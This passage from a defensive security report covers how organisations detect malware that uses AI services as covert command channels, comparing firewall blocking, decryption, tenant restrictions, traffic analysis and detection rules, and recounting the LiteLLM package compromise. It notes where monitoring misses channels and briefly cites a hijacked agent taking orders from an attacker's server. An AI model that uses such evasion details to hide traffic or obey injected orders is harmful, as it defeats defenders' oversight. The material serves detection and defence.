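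A provider could estimate what share of covert channels its monitoring catches by checking the cases that outsiders report. If researchers and victims reported 40 covert channels in a year and the provider had already flagged 24 of them, its monitoring would have caught 60% of that group. The estimate is useful only if the reported channels resemble the unreported ones. They may not, because outsiders tend to find malware that leaves traces on a victim's machine. There is also far too little data so far, since SesameOp is the only clear case.

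A controlled test would give an answer sooner. Independent testers could run harmless channels of known types through accounts unknown to the monitoring team, then count how many the provider found and how long it took. They would need to report false alarms from ordinary traffic too, because a provider could catch every test channel by flagging every account.

Outsiders would also need to know how much traffic the monitoring covers. A 90% detection rate would mean much less if the monitoring excluded zero-retention customers and all reseller traffic. Providers could publish how many accounts they closed for each kind of abuse, who first noticed the abuse, how long after the first malicious request they closed the account, and how many closures they reversed on appeal. Providers have good reason to keep their detection rules secret, but yearly totals like these would give attackers very little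 help in evading them.

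## What an organization can see and block on its own network

An AI provider can see which account sent a request, but usually not whether the program that sent it belonged on the machine. The organization that owns the machine can check this, and it also knows which of its computers have a reason to contact an AI service. These advantages apply only to traffic that crosses the organization's own network, so they don't help with leaks such as ShadowLeak, where OpenAI's servers sent the data directly to the attacker's.

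### What encrypted traffic still shows

Suppose an implant on an office computer checks an OpenAI account for orders every five minutes. The company's firewall would log 288 short connections a day, many of them at night when nobody is at work, and record the computer, destination, time and amount of data for each. A person using ChatGPT would leave a much less regular pattern. However, many legitimate programs also contact online services on a schedule, so the pattern is only a reason to look further.

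An organization may not even be able to tell which AI service a computer is contacting. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) studied how companies can find AI agents that employees use without approval. They explain that many AI services share content-delivery networks, groups of servers that also host unrelated sites, so a network address may not identify the service. Monitors can often read the service's name at the start of a connection, but a newer standard called Encrypted Client Hello hides it. The name may still appear in the computer's DNS lookup, the request that turns a domain name into a network address.

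The firewall also can't identify which program opened the connection. Monitoring software that the company has installed on a managed machine can record both the program and the user. The program is often the most useful detail, because a connection to OpenAI is normal for a code editor but would need explaining if it came from a program that prints invoices.

### What decryption adds and costs

To decrypt traffic, a company installs its own certificate on employees' devices and routes their connections through a proxy. The proxy decrypts each request, inspects it and re-encrypts it before sending it on. The company can then read prompts and uploaded files, and see which account or API key each request uses.

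Decrypting SesameOp's traffic could have revealed an API key that the company had never issued, which is much stronger evidence than regular timing. It would not have revealed the orders, because the attackers had encrypted them separately. Decryption would also have exposed CLOSEDQUORUM's menu of actions and the address of the website in Check Point's relay.

Decryption can also break legitimate software. OpenAI's *Corporate Network Controls in ChatGPT Enterprise* explains that the ChatGPT desktop and mobile apps accept only certain certificates, so a company has to add its own certificate to the apps' list on every device. Microsoft tells customers not to decrypt traffic to its device-registration addresses, because decryption interferes with the certificates that devices use to identify themselves.

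The privacy risk is harder to reduce. Employees ask chatbots about their health and paste in confidential documents, and the proxy handles all of it in readable form. An intruder who took over the proxy could read it too. The law may also limit monitoring. In France, as Canale and Soulis note, an employer with at least 50 employees must inform and consult the works council before introducing a way to monitor staff.

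### How the controls compare

Some companies send all their AI requests through an AI gateway, a program that forwards them to the providers and keeps the API keys in one place. The table compares AI gateways with six other controls.

| Control | What it stops | What it misses | What it disrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking unused AI services | Channels through those services | Channels through services the company uses | Employees who want to try a new service |
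| Denying servers' egress by default | Connections to unapproved destinations | An attacker's account at an approved destination | Updates and new software, until someone approves their destinations |
| Tenant restrictions | An attacker's account at a provider that supports them | Stolen company keys, and anonymous use unless the company blocks it separately | Personal accounts at work |
| Decryption | Nothing alone, but it reveals content and keys | Messages the attacker has encrypted separately | Privacy, and apps that reject the company's certificate |
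| Central AI gateway | Direct connections to AI services, if the firewall blocks them | An infected machine that has permission to use the gateway | All the company's AI software, if the gateway fails |
| Timing and volume analysis | Nothing alone, but it can flag odd patterns | Channels that resemble normal use | Little, apart from time spent on false alarms |
| Alerts on unusual programs | Nothing alone, but they can lead staff to an implant | Implants inside programs that normally use AI | Developers whose scripts trigger alerts |

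### Blocking destinations

A company that uses no AI services can block them all, which would have prevented SesameOp from reaching OpenAI from its network. Listing them takes more work than it seems. Canale and Soulis compiled 184 entries in nine categories, from well-known providers to companies that resell access to other firms' models. An earlier version omitted one of the Anthropic API's address ranges. Eight of the 184 entries, including Hugging Face, also serve purposes unrelated to AI, so blocking them could interrupt other work.

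Denying egress by default means blocking all outbound traffic except to the destinations a machine needs, so the company doesn't need a complete list of AI services. This is practical for many servers. A payroll server, for instance, might need to reach only a bank, a tax office and a source of software updates. The approach is much harder to apply to laptops, whose users visit new sites every day. The few smaller firms that restrict egress this way are typically in high-security sectors, according to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*.

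After investigating SesameOp, Microsoft advised companies to review their firewall and web server logs often, and to set their firewalls and proxies to limit unauthorized access to services. These measures help against a channel like SesameOp only if the company decides which services each machine may use, because a firewall that allowed web traffic to any reputable company would have let SesameOp's traffic through.

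### Tenant restrictions

Once a company has approved a provider's domain, it still has to deal with attackers who hold accounts there. Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* describes a check that works as follows:

1. A program on the company's network sends a request to Claude.
2. The company's proxy decrypts the request and adds a list of the organizations whose accounts it permits.
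3. Anthropic compares the account behind the request with the list.
4. If the account belongs to any other organization, Anthropic refuses the request.

Tenant restrictions apply across a whole network and cover the website, the desktop app, API keys and login tokens, so an implant that carried an attacker's Anthropic key would get an error message. The proxy that Anthropic built into Cowork's sandbox makes a similar check for a single session.

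The protection depends on the company's proxy. In its instructions for government agencies, Anthropic warns that the protection does not restrict requests that bypass the proxy, such as those from a laptop outside the agency's network. The proxy must also replace any list that a device sends, rather than add a second one.

Other providers' versions cover different traffic. OpenAI describes a restriction for ChatGPT's website, but SesameOp used OpenAI's API, which has a separate address. The restriction also does not cover people who use ChatGPT without logging in, so OpenAI tells companies to block anonymous use separately. Otherwise, a web-fetch relay like Check Point's could get past the restriction, because there would be no account to compare with the list. Microsoft has the proxy add the list when a user signs in, so the check would not affect a request that uses an API key instead of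 a sign-in.

None of these checks stops malware that uses a stolen company key, as NIK C2 can.

### Timing and volume analysis

A company that doesn't want to decrypt traffic can try to learn more from the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) explains that most AI services send each token as soon as the model produces it. The packets' sizes and timing therefore depend partly on what the model is writing.

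According to Canale and Soulis, that study identified which agent had produced a sample of traffic, with an F1 score of 0.866. An F1 score combines the share of a method's answers that are right with the share of cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1. Canale and Soulis also report that *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) identified the model behind encrypted traffic with 97.7% balanced accuracy, an average that gives each model equal weight.

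Both studies measured what an eavesdropper could learn about users, not how well a company could find malware. The technique seems better suited to CLOSEDQUORUM, which queries models, than to SesameOp. No model generated text for SesameOp, so its traffic contained no stream of tokens to analyze.

Canale and Soulis list practical drawbacks. The company needs equipment on the network path and has to train a system to recognize each agent and provider. The result is a probability and does not identify the program or user responsible. The privacy advantage over decryption is also smaller than it appears, because earlier researchers identified the topic of 53% of an assistant's responses from encrypted traffic alone.

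### Finding the program responsible

On managed machines, a defender can check which programs contact an AI service. Microsoft published a search for this, called a hunting query, with its SesameOp report. The query takes the connections to OpenAI's API that Microsoft's security software has recorded and counts, for each program, the connections, the days on which they occurred and the devices involved.

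An analyst then looks for programs that don't fit. A code editor that contacts OpenAI from 300 programmers' computers is probably part of their work. A utility that does so from one server, every day for two months, is worth investigating. The query only produces the list, so the analyst has to know what is normal for the company. The query also covers only OpenAI's API, so it would miss a channel through another provider.

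A detection rule automates part of that judgment by raising an alert whenever an event meets its conditions. The security company Elastic publishes one in Elastic's *Connection to Common Large Language Model Endpoints*. It applies to Windows and macOS and covers more than 120 AI-related domains. An alert follows when either of two kinds of program looks up one of them:

- an unsigned program in certain locations, meaning one without a valid digital signature to identify its publisher;
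- a common scripting tool, which runs whatever instructions someone gives it and which attackers often use for that reason.

The rule exempts browsers and some other software that people would expect to contact these services. Elastic created it on September 1, 2025, two months before Microsoft published its SesameOp report. Elastic's stated concern was malware that uses a model to decide what to do.

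Elastic's rule might have missed SesameOp, whose code ran inside Microsoft programming utilities. Microsoft's query would have listed the utility by name, but an analyst might have assumed a developer was using it normally. Elastic rates the rule's alerts as medium severity and warns that trusted applications can trigger them. Programmers often use scripting tools to call AI services, so the rule will produce more false alarms in a software company than in a law firm.

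CAIRN, Cisco Talos's toolkit, looks for traces of AI use in data about suspicious files. These searches instead depend on what a program does on the organization's own machines, so they can find an implant that no researcher has seen before, but only after it has started to communicate.

Elastic's *GenAI Process Connection to Unusual Domain* rule raises an alert when an AI tool on a Mac contacts a domain that is unusual for it. This could expose a hijacked agent that starts taking orders from an attacker's server, as in Rehberger's Agent Commander demonstration. The rule would be less useful if the orders were on GitHub, which many agents visit anyway, or if the agent did research on the web, since such agents constantly contact new domains.

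### What tests have measured

Neither Microsoft nor Elastic publishes a detection rate or a false-alarm rate with these searches. The closest measurements come from Canale and Soulis, who tested ways to find unapproved AI agents on a Windows laptop. They wrote 12 artificial agents that contacted AI services or stand-ins for those services, and compared the agents with nine harmless workloads. Three of the workloads were "behavioral twins", which ran the same code as an agent but contacted a service unrelated to AI.

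Two of the detection rules relied only on behavior, matching any program that had an encrypted connection to the internet and also ran commands on the computer. The researchers' own tool, Agent Detector, also checked whether the service at the other end was an AI service. A fourth method searched only for the names of known AI programs. The table shows the majority result over five runs with an ordinary user's permissions.

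| Method | Agents found, out of 12 | Harmless workloads flagged, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 | 0 |
| Behavior, scripting tools and similar programs only | 9 | 4 |
| Behavior, any program | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

Both behavior rules wrongly flagged all three twins and an ordinary installation of a software package, so about 30% of their alarms were false. On the researcher's own computer, the broader rule also flagged a code editor and the Windows desktop program. The result supports Microsoft and Elastic's approach of considering the destination together with the program.

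Agent Detector's perfect score overstates its reliability, because the researchers had corrected the tool after seeing some of the same tests and scanned each agent within seconds of starting it. It found two of the 12 agents in only three of the five runs. In 40 scans at random moments, it reported an intermittently connected agent 15 times. For some services, it could identify a connection only for the first few minutes, so hourly scans would usually miss a long-running one. Recording connections continuously would avoid much of this problem but produce far more data.

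The researchers also disguised only one of the 12 agents, by renaming the program that ran it. The test shows which kinds of evidence can separate an AI agent from similar software, but a company can't use the results to estimate what share of real implants it would catch.

### Why a narrower search can work better

Providers' monitoring can produce mostly false alarms because abuse is rare, and a company's detection rules have the same problem. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose a company has 10,000 devices, one of which has an implant that communicates through an AI service. A rule detects 99% of infected machines and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. The expected number of false alarms is

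9,999 × 0.001 ≈ 10.

About ten false alarms therefore accompany one true one. The company could instead apply the rule only to its 500 servers that have no reason to contact an AI service. If the infected machine is one of them, the expected number of false alarms is

499 × 0.001 ≈ 0.5.

| | All 10,000 devices | 500 servers |
|---|---|---|
| Infected machines | 1 | 1 |
| Expected true alarms | 0.99 | 0.99 |
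| Expected false alarms | About 10 | About 0.5 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | About 9% | About 66% |

The rule is equally accurate in both cases, but the results differ because the smaller group contains fewer uncompromised machines to flag by mistake. In practice, the servers' false-alarm rate would probably be below 0.1%, because they run fewer programs and nobody uses them to try out new AI tools.

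A search of the servers will miss an implant on a laptop. A company could respond immediately to every server alert and periodically review its other devices with something like Microsoft's query. Even ten false alarms become a burden if the same programs trigger them every day, so staff need a way to approve a program after checking it.

### The AI gateway and the LiteLLM compromise

A central gateway makes several of these controls easier to apply. If the firewall lets only the gateway contact AI services, any other machine that tries is suspicious. An implant that uses an attacker's key, such as SesameOp, can't connect directly, and the gateway can refuse to forward requests that use outside keys. Employees' computers no longer need to store the company's keys, so NIK C2 would have fewer to steal. The gateway can also log every prompt without a separate decryption system, because programs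 send it their requests in a form it can read.

But an attacker who compromises the gateway may get the keys for every provider the company uses, and perhaps its prompts. In March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway that programmers can also build into their own software. They uploaded two poisoned versions to PyPI, the main public library of Python packages.

According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the poisoned versions contained malicious code in the gateway component. The code searched for passwords and keys, including those for cloud services and databases, then encrypted what it found and sent it to a domain that contained LiteLLM's name but did not belong to the project. The attackers exploited companies' trust in a tool for managing AI services, but they did not use an AI service as a covert channel.

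LiteLLM believes that the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner it used in preparing new releases.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads of the poisoned versions. That is not the number of victims, because automated systems often download the same package many times. PyPI reports that 2 hours and 32 minutes passed between the upload and the quarantine, while LiteLLM puts the exposure at about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure is more credible because, at LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, 40 minutes would produce only about 68,000 downloads.

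Many systems installed the malware because they automatically requested the newest version of LiteLLM. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations did this. Customers who ran the gateway from LiteLLM's official Docker image, which bundles the gateway with everything it needs, were unaffected because the image specified exact versions of its components.

PyPI recommends lock files, which record each package's exact version and digital fingerprint so that an installation can't silently pick up new code. It also recommends waiting before installing new releases, for example for three days. Three days would have been long enough in this case, but waiting also delays urgent security fixes unless the company exempts them.

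A waiting period also depends on someone else noticing the malware in time. Trend Micro, a security company, reports that people discovered the LiteLLM attack because a bug in the malicious code crashed their machines. A version without that bug might have gone unnoticed for longer than three days.

A company can also limit what an attacker gains from a poisoned gateway. The gateway needs to contact only a few AI providers and internal systems, so blocking all other outbound traffic would have stopped the upload to the attackers' domain. Developers' laptops and build systems that installed the same package would have needed their own protection.

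The company can also make stolen keys harder to use. OpenAI lets customers restrict their API requests to up to 50 network addresses or ranges, and recommends this for systems with fixed addresses, which central gateways usually have. A copied key then won't work from another network, but an intruder who still controls the gateway can use it there.
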